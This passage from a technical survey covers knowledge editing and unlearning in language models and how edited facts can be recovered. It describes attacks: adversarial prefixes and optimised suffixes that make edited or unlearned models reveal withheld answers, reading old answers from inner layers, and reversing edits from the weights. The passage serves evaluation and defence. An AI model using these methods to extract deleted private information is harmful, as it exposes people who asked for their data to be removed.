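| MEND | 35.16 | 34.47 | 33.73 |
| Fine-tuning | 49.45 | 30.68 | 29.07 |

On the plain prompt, all seven methods had efficacy scores of at least 94%, so the standard test gave no warning.

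These percentages describe facts that are unusually easy to bring back, not edits in general. Xie and colleagues built the test set by editing each fact with ROME, MEMIT and MEND and keeping only the cases in which at least one of those edits had already reverted. Running the same contexts on a random sample of edits would give the share of all edits that revert, which is the rate an editor needs.

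The selection also affects comparisons between methods, because it should raise the rates of the three methods used in it. AlphaEdit was not one of them, so its rate of 72.53% suggests that it was more vulnerable than ROME to Wikipedia summaries in this model. The order differs in other models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT's edits reverted least often with summaries, at 34.52%, but in the 14-billion-parameter version they reverted in 74.21% of cases, more often than ROME's. Correcting ROME's code made no consistent difference.

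All three contexts also contain the old answer, and language models tend to copy words from their context. A model might therefore answer "Seattle" after reading it several times even if nothing in its weights linked the tower to the city. A simple control is to put "Denver" in the same context. If the model then answers "Denver" as often, the test is measuring copying. If it returns only to "Seattle", the old association is probably still there.

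### How these contexts work

Xie and colleagues compared the model's internal vectors on the plain prompt with those on the prompt with added text. They copied vectors from the second run into the first, one layer at a time, and tracked the probabilities of the two answers.

At the last subject token, copying mattered mostly in the earlier layers, where it lowered the probability of the new object. With the added text present, Xie and colleagues used the logit lens and found weaker support for the new object there, for instance in layers 5 to 15, but the old object still ranked below the new one. The text seems to weaken the edit at this position without restoring the old fact. The formula for the match *a* would predict this if the added words changed the key at "Needle", though Xie and colleagues did not measure the key.

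At the last token of the prompt, copying mattered in the later layers, where the old object overtook the new one. Some later attention layers strongly supported the old object, while the MLP layers reduced its probability. When Xie and colleagues set the output of selected attention layers to zero, the old object no longer overtook the new one. Holmov and colleagues attribute the success of edits to later attention layers, so the same part of the network may determine both whether an edit succeeds and whether the old object returns.

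They then disabled only the heads whose outputs most strongly favoured the old object. In LLaMA3-8B edited with ROME, the old object's probability fell from 57.17% to 35.58% and the new object's rose from 16.49% to 20.71%. The pattern was similar for both editors and all three models. The old object still remained more likely on average in every case, so these heads account for only part of the reversion.

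To look inside the heads, they split each output matrix by singular value decomposition, which writes the head's output as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

$$z = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i.$$

The directions $u_i$ come from the weights, and the coefficients $\lambda_i$ depend on the prompt. For one head in layer 27, the 5% of directions that contributed most to the old object were enough to place it among the top five decoded tokens in 64.39% of cases, compared with 4.55% for the new object. Removing the top 10% of directions from the selected heads lowered the old object's probability from 61.41% to 48.64%.

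Xie and colleagues conclude that these directions contain the original knowledge, but their evidence shows only that the heads help bring the old answer back. Because the coefficients depend on the prompt, a head that copies "Seattle" from the added text would give the same result.

A smaller experiment tested unlearning, which trains a model to withhold information. It optimised meaningless-looking suffixes until a 3-billion-parameter Llama model revealed answers it had been refusing to give, and again found later attention heads that favoured the old answer. Copying is a less likely explanation here, unless the suffixes contained parts of the answers. The experiment covered only 50 prompts.

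### Damage to the rest of the model

An edit can pass every test about its own fact and still harm other abilities. The standard datasets check only a few neighbouring facts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, look for wider changes by adding noise to the token vectors of an edited prompt. Their stability score is the cosine similarity between the model's final internal vectors before and after editing, multiplied by 100. In GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit scored 99.60 for efficacy but 67.70 for stability. The stability score is hard to interpret on its own because a slightly noisy version of "Space Needle" may still mean the Space Needle. If it does, the output should change, so even a perfect edit would score below 100.

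Damage grows as edits accumulate. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another in each of three models. Under realistic testing, ROME's success rate fell to 0.001 in all three, even with the corrected code. Gupta and colleagues had used the same correction on GPT-J and found that nearly all accumulated CounterFact edits still worked. The models and facts differ between the studies, but CounterFact's score is also much easier to do well on. Even with teacher forcing, ROME scored no more than 0.114 on QAEdit.

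They also followed five batches of 20 MEMIT edits in Llama-3-8b. The first batch worked well initially but became less effective with each new batch, and later batches worked less well from the start. An editor who tests only the newest edits would miss the decline in older ones.

Some harm doesn't appear in tests of factual answers at all. Many applications give a model retrieved documents along with a question, and the model has to choose between a document and what it remembers. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, measured this choice on facts that nobody had edited. For a question *q* and a passage *c*, the measure is

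$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q,c),$$

where $y_{\text{mem}}$ is the answer the unedited model remembers and $y_{\text{alt}}$ is a competing answer. A positive value means that the model prefers the competing answer. Some passages agreed with the model's memory, some gave a genuine update, and others made false claims, with or without an appeal to authority.

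The size of *M* can serve as a measure of confidence. If it is reliable, an application can cut its error rate by answering only when *M* is far from zero. Anand sorted the decisions by confidence and averaged the error rate over every possible cut-off, so a higher average means confidence is less useful. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after 1,000 CounterFact edits, tested on 174 other facts.

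| Change to the model | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 0 |
| Random noise of matching size | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.0054 |
| Edits by gentle LoRA training | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.1067 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.1024 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 30.70 | 0.1636 |

LoRA training left MMLU accuracy unchanged but nearly tripled perplexity and made the model much worse at judging evidence. General damage doesn't seem to explain the worse judgment. Random noise that cut MMLU accuracy to 0.3725 raised the average error by only 0.0876, less than MEMIT did with MMLU accuracy at 0.6050.

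When a passage contradicted the model's remembered answer, the model kept that answer more often after LoRA training and followed the passage more often after MEMIT. A test that checked only whether the edited model relies too much on documents would therefore have missed the effect of LoRA training.

The harm also appeared when the model answered freely from retrieved documents. Accuracy fell from 0.592 to 0.471 after LoRA training and to 0.454 after MEMIT. The test was deliberately hard because every question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one. Anand did not test ROME. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the LoRA result in Mistral-7B ranged from 0.0467 to 0.1493 when only the order of the edits changed.

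In the same experiments, three of the five combinations of model and method ended at about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. They included AlphaEdit in Qwen2.5-7B and MEMIT in Mistral-7B. The edits still had a success rate of 1.00, and the neighbourhood results looked normal. Anand had estimated the statistics of ordinary keys from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have made these two methods less stable. Whatever the cause, the editing scores did not reveal that the model had stopped working, so a run of many edits needs a general ability test at regular intervals.

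### How far a clean result reaches

An edit that passes all these checks has changed the answer for the kinds of prompt tested, including some designed to reverse the change, without obvious harm to the abilities measured. The strength of this conclusion is limited by the number of prompts. If the old answer returns with frequency *p*, the chance of seeing no returns in *n* independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5% when *p* is about $3/n$, so even if "Seattle" never appears in 100 tests, it could still return in about 3% of similar contexts.

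The estimate applies only to contexts chosen in the same way as those in the test. Someone trying to recover the old answer, "Seattle", can search for the few contexts that produce it. Even if the model answers every test question correctly, they may still be able to recover "Seattle" by reading the model's internal vectors or training it further.

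## Testing for knowledge that the answers do not show

A recovery test looks for the old answer in ways other than asking ordinary questions. The tester can collect many guesses instead of one, read the vectors inside the model, train a short prefix for the prompt, alter the edited weights, or train the model further. If "Seattle" comes back and the test didn't supply it, the edit suppressed the old fact without removing it.

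### Twenty guesses instead of one

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, look beyond the model's top answer. They call a deletion incomplete if the old answer appears anywhere in a set of *B* candidates that someone draws from the edited model. For *N* facts with old answers $y_i$ and candidate sets $C_i$, the success rate is

$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i \in C_i],$$

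where the bracketed term is 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 if it isn't.

The test allows several guesses because an attacker may be able to check each one, as with a password, or act on all of them, for instance by harassing someone at every likely email address. A person who has asked for their phone number to be deleted would also probably not be satisfied if it still appeared in a list of ten guesses.

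They drew candidates from GPT-J in three ways, each giving 20:

- Head projection applies the logit lens to the running vector at layers 17 to 21 and takes the four most likely tokens from each.
- Probability delta takes the tokens whose probability rises most from one layer to the next, two from each of ten layers. An old answer may rise in the middle of the network before the edit's effect pushes it down again.
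- Input rephrasing needs only the model's outputs. A paraphrasing model writes four rewordings of the question, and the tester samples five answers to each.

The main experiment used ROME on 587 CounterFact facts with one-token answers, all of which GPT-J had answered correctly. Each edit trained the model to reply "dummy" instead of the old answer. The better of the two internal methods recovered 38% of the old answers, and rephrasing recovered 29%. Probability delta still recovered 18% with a single guess. Allowing more than 20 candidates added little.

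The Space Needle edit writes in a false city, though, and Patil and colleagues found that recovery rates depend heavily on the aim of the edit. The table gives these rates, in percent, for ROME in GPT-J with 20 candidates. The internal columns show the better result from the two internal methods, and the last column shows how many points of accuracy the model lost on neighbouring CounterFact subjects.

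| Aim of the edit | CounterFact, internal | CounterFact, rephrasing | zsRE, internal | zsRE, rephrasing | Neighbour loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply "dummy" | 37.65 | 29.02 | 59.13 | 13.00 | 3.76 |
| Give a false object | 99.83 | 20.10 | 45.07 | 10.35 | 9.60 |
| Make the old object unlikely | 25.38 | 22.83 | 43.83 | 15.64 | 8.74 |
| Keep it out of the top tokens at many layers | 20.27 | 27.77 | 56.83 | 18.50 | 6.35 |
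| Spread probability evenly at many layers | 2.39 | 27.94 | 2.86 | 18.50 | 6.27 |
| Make it unlikely on rewordings too | 60.65 | 29.30 | 84.80 | 29.07 | 6.17 |

The 99.83% rate for false objects comes from the test closest to ordinary factual editing, and it is suspiciously high. One reason could be that the vector for "Paris" resembles those for other cities, so writing it in leaves "Seattle" ranked near the top in the middle layers, while the vector for "dummy" does not resemble them. That effect seems too weak to explain the result for nearly every fact. A scoring error that counted the new object as the old one would also produce a rate close to 100%, so the rate should be checked before anyone relies on it.

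### How often the answer would turn up anyway

Limiting the test to known facts ensures that there was something to delete, but it doesn't show how often the right answer would appear in a list of 20 by chance. Many CounterFact relations have few plausible answers. For example, a list of 20 common languages will usually include a person's mother tongue, even if the model knows nothing about the person.

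A tester can estimate the chance rate by swapping answers between facts with the same relation, for example by looking for "Chicago" among the Space Needle's candidates. Suppose the true old objects appear in a share *r* of the lists and the swapped ones in a share *g*. If a real trace always puts the answer on the list, the share of facts that left a trace is about

$$q = \frac{r - g}{1 - g}.$$

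If *r* is 0.38 and *g* is an invented 0.20, *q* is 0.225. Patil and colleagues don't report a rate for swapped answers, so the real correction could be smaller or larger.

Someone checking a single edit, who can't average over many facts, can rank "Seattle" among, say, 100 cities by logit lens score and compare this with its rank when the prompt names an invented tower. Seattle's general popularity affects both ranks, so only a clear difference between them counts as a trace of the old fact.

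### Defences that work against one test

The best defence changes what ROME's search for a value rewards. Instead of making a particular word likely, it makes the token distribution that the logit lens reads at each of several layers as even as possible. Writing $D^{(\ell)}$ for the distribution at layer $\ell$ and *L* for the set of layers, the search maximises the average entropy

$$-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\sum_{y} D^{(\ell)}_y \log D^{(\ell)}_y.$$

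On CounterFact, this cut recovery from GPT-J's internal states from 38% to 2.4%. It also moderately increased the loss of accuracy on neighbours, from 3.76 to 6.27 points.

The defence was much less reliable elsewhere. In GPT-2 XL, probability delta recovered 41.43% of the answers with the defence and 34.29% after the plain "dummy" edit. When the edits were made with MEMIT in GPT-J, 39.01% of the answers were still recoverable. The defence also optimises the same readout that the test uses, so a low score shows only that the logit lens can't find the old answer. A classifier trained on the same vectors might still find it.

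It also did not help against rephrasing, which still recovered 28% of the answers. Patil and colleagues tried to prevent this by including five generated rewordings in each edit. The old answer then stayed hidden on those rewordings but came back on others. ROME's formula may partly explain this, because extra rewordings change the value it computes, but the update is still matched to a single key. More aggressive editing lowered the recovery rate but reduced the model's accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 points.

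These results date from 2023, and researchers have since found other ways to recover the old facts. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* cites a 2026 method by Baser, Nawal and colleagues that tries unusual ways of splitting a question's words into tokens until the old answer appears. The method does not change the model's weights, but it needs many attempts for each fact.

### One prefix for many edits

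Searching separately for every fact is slow, so *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* trains a single prefix with a method called MEMENTO and applies that prefix to edits not used in training.

1. An editor writes 1,000 false CounterFact facts into a model.
2. The tester places 16 trainable vectors before each prompt. Training adjusts only these vectors, raising the old object's probability and pushing it above the new object's. Two further terms limit changes on unrelated text and pull the model's predictions towards those it made before the edit.
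3. The tester puts the finished prefix before prompts about 1,000 other edited facts.

With the prefix in place, the edited model's top token matched the unedited model's on 80.07% of these prompts, averaged over three models and five editors. Averages for each pairing of model and editor ranged from 72% to 86%. The shared weight mask of Holmov and colleagues reached 73.07% in the same comparison. A prefix trained on one editor's edits also worked on the other editors' edits, with average scores between 74% and 83%.

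The 16 vectors don't correspond to words, so using them requires access to the model's input layer. A second version searches for 16 ordinary tokens that can be typed as text, and it restored the top token on 49.0% of prompts. Finding these tokens requires access to the weights, but anyone who can prompt the model can then use them.

The full training procedure requires the unedited model, which an outsider may not have. But training only to raise the old object's probability, without the other three terms, still gave between 74.5% and 82% on MEMIT edits. This simpler training made the models worse at predicting other text. GPT-J's perplexity rose to 4.13 times its normal level, compared with 1.97 times under the full procedure.

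ROME was not among the five editors (MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE, RECT and CoME), which all compute keys and values the way MEMIT does. The prefix weakened MEMIT's updates by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3 8B, apparently by changing the subject's key, so it should affect ROME too. However, the reduction was similar for facts that came back and facts that didn't, so weakening the edit is not enough to bring a fact back, and the rate for ROME could differ a good deal from 80%.

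### What the 80% counts

As with the shared mask, the edited model can return to its earlier top token without giving the true answer. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL stated the correct fact on only 21.7% of prompts, as judged by a language model. With MEMIT edits and the prefix, its top token matched the earlier one on 79% of prompts. Most of those matches can't be recovered facts, because the unedited model hadn't stated the correct fact on those prompts.

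The prefix also raised the share of correct answers across the three unedited models, from 35.8% to 55.1%. When only continuations that begin with the correct answer are counted, the share rose from 21.1% to 50.9%. This larger gain suggests that the prefix works partly by making the models answer at once instead of starting with other words.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 80%. Without the prefix, unedited Llama 3 began with the right answer on 29.1% of prompts. If the MEMIT-edited model with the prefix matched those outputs on 84% of prompts, it could have begun with the right answer on at most 45.1%. The same kind of prefix raised the unedited model to 71.8%. With the prefix, the two models would then have to differ on more than a quarter of the prompts, although their final internal vectors were almost identical. Either the two measurements used different prompts or matches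 were scored more loosely than described.

### Residual knowledge or a general aid to recall

A prefix that improves answers in any model could succeed on an edited one for two reasons. It may help the model retrieve facts that ordinary prompts miss. It may also encode which answers are common for each relation, which would help the model guess. For example, a footballer's name is a clue to the language he speaks. The prefix's success would show that an old fact survived the edit only if the model retrieved that fact instead of guessing it.

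A tester can measure the guessing with facts the model never knew, such as invented people with randomly assigned languages or real facts from after the model's training data ends. The invented answers shouldn't be predictable from the names, and the mix of answers should match that in the edited facts. As a similar check, the tester can train another prefix on the same prompts with the old objects shuffled within each relation. That prefix can still learn which answers are common but receives no consistent signal about individual subjects.

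To find out how much the edit removed, the tester puts the same prefix before the same prompts in the unedited model. Let *e* be the share of old objects recovered from the edited model, *u* the share from the unedited model and *n* the share of "correct" answers on never-known facts. The retained share is then

$$\text{retained} = \frac{e - n}{u - n}.$$

With invented rates of 50%, 55% and 15%, this comes to 35/40, or 87.5%. The edit would have removed very little, even though half the old objects didn't come back.

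*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* compares the internal vectors of MEMIT-edited and unedited models. At the last token of the prompt, the two models' final vectors had cosine similarities of 0.80, 0.68 and 0.66 in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3. When both models received the prefix, the similarities rose to 0.993, 0.991 and 0.987, so the edit has almost no effect on what the model computes when the prefix is present. This agreement is better evidence of suppression than the headline rate, because a general aid to recall would not by itself make the two models agree.

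On unedited models, the weight mask lowered the share of correct answers in 14 of 15 settings, in one case from 21.7% to 4.4%. So the mask can't be reversing edits by improving recall in general.

Another useful comparison would be a prefix trained only on an unedited model. If it recovered as many old objects as a prefix trained on edits, recovery would require no examples of edits, and whoever edited the model would have to assume that many other prompts could recover them too.

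### Undoing an edit from the edited weights alone

ROME's update is often so large that someone can find it in the edited matrix without having seen the original. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, use singular value decomposition to write the edited matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size:

$$W' = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

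Suppose the largest piece of the original matrix has size 5 and the update has size 50. The largest piece of the edited matrix will then be nearly the same as the update, so dropping that piece removes most of the edit. If the update also has size 5, it mixes with the matrix's own pieces, and no single piece contains it.

In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece was almost parallel to ROME's update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and 0.20 in Llama 3 8B, where the update was spread over several of the largest pieces.

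Youssef and colleagues tested this on 310 successful ROME edits of CounterFact facts, each made in a separate copy of the model. The table shows how often (in percent) the edited model's next token matched the unedited model's after they dropped the largest pieces.

| Pieces dropped | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 87.10 | 32.26 | 5.48 | 31.94 |
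| 5 | 91.29 | 77.42 | 66.77 | 56.77 |
| 10 | 93.87 | 78.06 | 76.77 | 62.90 |
| 15 | 93.87 | 78.71 | 80.00 | 62.58 |

The highest rate was 94.52%, in GPT-2 XL with 11 pieces dropped. That matrix has up to 1,600 pieces, so dropping less than 1% of them restored nearly all the earlier predictions. They were hardest to restore in Qwen, which still produced the new object for about a quarter of the facts even after 15 pieces were dropped.

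Like the mask, this deletion does not supply the old answers. It also needs no training, list of edited facts or copy of the original weights, so anyone who downloads an edited open model can try it. This largely answers how much an outsider can recover from a ROME edit, at least in these four models.

The 310 facts again include some that the unedited model may not have known. A test of removal should exclude these. It should also delete the same number of pieces from the unedited matrix to measure how much the deletion alone changes the answers.

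An edited matrix can reveal its new object too. Youssef and colleagues trained the other weights in the edited layer on 600 edited matrices, so that the model would output the new object from each edit. On relations absent from the training, the model output the correct object for 99.70% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 87.45% in Qwen2.5. In the running example, this method would reveal "Paris" but not the Space Needle or Seattle. An attacker would still learn that someone had changed an answer to "Paris", which narrows the search.

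### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Dropping whole pieces undoes every edit in the matrix. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to reverse only chosen edits. Their method keeps the largest pieces but multiplies each entry of the vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ by a trainable number between 0 and 1, called a gate. It then rescales each vector to its original length.

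The method builds a training target for the gates from the edited model itself, by dropping the largest pieces as before. Training makes the gated model's predictions on the chosen facts resemble those of this rough substitute for the original model. A second loss term penalises changes at any token other than the last subject token, where the edit acts. The tester has to know which subjects and relations to reverse, but not the old answers.

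Jiang and colleagues made 100 ROME edits to CounterFact facts in each model and reversed 50 of them. The table shows the percentage agreement on the next token for reworded prompts.

| | GPT-2 XL | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen facts: agreement with unedited model before reversal | 21 | 31 | 28 |
| Chosen facts: agreement with unedited model after reversal | 96 | 84 | 76 |
| Other edits: agreement with edited model after reversal | 74 | 90 | 84 |
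| Other edits: the same, if whole pieces are dropped | 21 | 31 | 31 |

The edits can therefore be separated to a considerable degree, even though one matrix holds all 100. But separating them doesn't require the gates. Writing the substitute model's answers back with AlphaEdit restored 85%, 81% and 76% of the chosen facts, and it preserved more of the other edits than the gates did in all three models. The gates did better on zsRE, where they kept 77% of the other edits in GPT-2 XL, compared with 47% for rewriting.

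Training on rewordings also left some of the edit in place on the original prompts. In Mistral, the divergence from the unedited model's predictions on the original prompts fell from 7.211 to 1.420, compared with 0.103 on the rewordings.

Edits spread over several layers were harder to reverse. Agreement on the chosen CounterFact facts reached 82%, 62% and 59% for MEMIT, and 84%, 55% and 50% for AlphaEdit. The substitute model on which the gates depend was also less accurate for these edits, at 61% for MEMIT in Llama 3, so the difficulty of reversing them does not show that these editors remove more of the old fact. The prefix restored the earlier top token for at least 84% of MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits in a closely related version of Llama 3, so the recovery rate can be low in one test and high in another.

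### An edit built to remove

Suppression might result from how ROME chooses its value, since nothing in its objective refers to the old output. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a term that does. The method looks for new outputs that are at right angles to all the vectors the edited layer previously wrote for the facts to be removed, and close to a neutral target, such as the vector that makes the model end its text.

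For small numbers of facts, it multiplies the whole matrix from the left by a projection that discards every direction in *M*. The layer then can't write in those directions for any subject, so the model may also lose some information about other landmarks in Seattle. A version for larger sets of facts uses gradient descent to find an update, which it adds to the matrix. Much like AlphaEdit's, this update is confined to little-used directions.

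The larger version removed 1,000 CounterFact facts from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The percentages below are the average probability of the old answer for removed facts, and a measure of how well unrelated answers are preserved for neighbours.

| Method | Removed facts | Rewordings | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.10 | 19.60 | 20.59 |
| ROME | 21.90 | 19.55 | 20.47 |
| MEMIT | 13.80 | 14.45 | 17.75 |
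| AlphaEdit | 1.40 | 10.20 | 15.68 |
| ZeroUnlearn, larger version | 0.00 | 5.10 | 12.41 |

The column after the 0.00 shows that the old answer kept about a quarter of its original probability on reworded prompts, so the 0.00 is not the complete erasure that Lin and colleagues describe. They also show that the layer's outputs for the removed facts form a separate cluster after the edit. The method optimises for this separation, so the cluster confirms that the optimisation worked at this layer but doesn't rule out the alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found in other layers.

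The edits in the ROME row probably did nothing. All three scores are within 0.2 points of the untouched model's, and perplexity moved only from 12.88 to 12.89, whereas 1,000 working ROME edits would have changed these figures more. The row is therefore better evidence about the settings used than about whether ROME can at least suppress a fact.

### Relearning some facts to recover others

Further training is a more powerful way to find old knowledge, but it can also teach the model the answer. The relearning test avoids this by training the model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others that don't follow from them. For example, if retraining the model on the Eiffel Tower's location also brings back "Seattle" for the Space Needle, that answer can't have come from the training text.

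Deeb and Roger (2024) proposed this design in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* For information learned in pretraining, fine-tuning on the accessible facts recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate others that had never seen the unwanted material. A little fine-tuning still brought the unwanted ability back, so matching the answers of a model that never learned the material does not show that the knowledge is gone.

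Both studies tested unlearning methods that train the model by gradient descent, so neither rate applies to rank-one edits. The prefix and mask experiments have the same division into training facts and test facts, but they train 16 input vectors or a mask and leave the model's other weights as they are. A relearning test of ROME could go as follows:

1. Choose 100 facts that the model answers correctly, and edit them all into one copy. Jiang and colleagues used this number because all their editors still performed well at that scale.
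2. Split the facts into two halves. Both halves should contain the same relations and a similar spread of old objects. If the training half is full of Seattle landmarks, the model may start answering "Seattle" to everything.
3. Check for links between the halves, such as the one through the 1962 World's Fair.
4. Fine-tune the edited model on the true answers for one half, and count how often it gives the old object for the other half.
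5. Give an unedited copy the same training, and do the same with a model that never knew the test facts.
6. Fine-tune another edited copy on unrelated text for the same number of steps. Ordinary fine-tuning already weakens many edits, so this shows how much of the return depends on relearning related facts.

The formula for the retained share also applies here. Suppose the edited model recovers 60% of the facts in the test half, the unedited copy recovers 80%, and the model that never knew the facts recovers 20%. The retained share is then (60 − 20)/(80 − 20), or two-thirds. With only 50 test facts, the 60% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the test should be repeated with different splits.

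The model that never knew the facts is the hardest part to obtain, because retraining a language model from scratch without them is too expensive for most testers. Testers can instead invent facts, teach them to one copy of a model but not another, edit them out of the first copy, and then put both copies through the same relearning. But Deeb and Roger's results suggest that removal can look more thorough for facts learned in a late round of fine-tuning than it would for facts from pretraining. Using real facts too obscure for the model to know avoids that problem, though their subjects will also be less familiar than the Space Needle.

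ROME edits may do badly on this test. The shared mask suggests that different edits have a component in common, and a model trained on half of the facts could learn to counter it for the rest. Training could also change the keys of all the subjects at once. If neither happened and the old objects did not return, that would be stronger evidence of removal than any of the output tests, provided that the tester had tried several learning rates and training lengths.

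### Choosing a test

The tests need different amounts of access, so the right one depends on who might look for the old fact. For a model available only through a text interface, rewordings and text prefixes matter most. For published weights, an editor should start by dropping the largest pieces of the edited matrix, because this takes little compute and has reversed most ROME edits in four models. In the table, an edit fails if the old object returns more often than it does in the control.

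| Test | Access needed | Control | What a failure proves | What a pass does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many sampled answers to rewordings | Text in and out | Look for the old objects of other facts with the same relation | Users can get the old answer by asking repeatedly | That no other wording or context would work |
| Candidates read from inner layers | Weights | The same swap, and prompts about invented subjects | The model's vectors still carry a trace of the old answer | That a trained classifier would find nothing |
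| Learned prefix of vectors | Weights and input layer | The same prefix on the unedited model and on facts it never knew | The old answer is still in the weights, and a changed input can bypass the edit | That a different prefix or a change to the weights would fail |
| Learned prefix of text | Weights to find it, then text only | As for the vector prefix | Anyone who has the text can bypass the edit | That a longer search would fail |
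| Dropping large pieces of the matrix, or masking weights | Weights | The same deletion in the unedited model, and facts it never knew | The remaining weights can supply the old answer | That edits too small or too widely spread to isolate have removed anything |
| Relearning on other removed facts | Weights and some of the true answers | The same training for an unedited model and for one that never knew the facts | The old answer survived and did not come from the training text | That longer training or better-chosen facts would fail |
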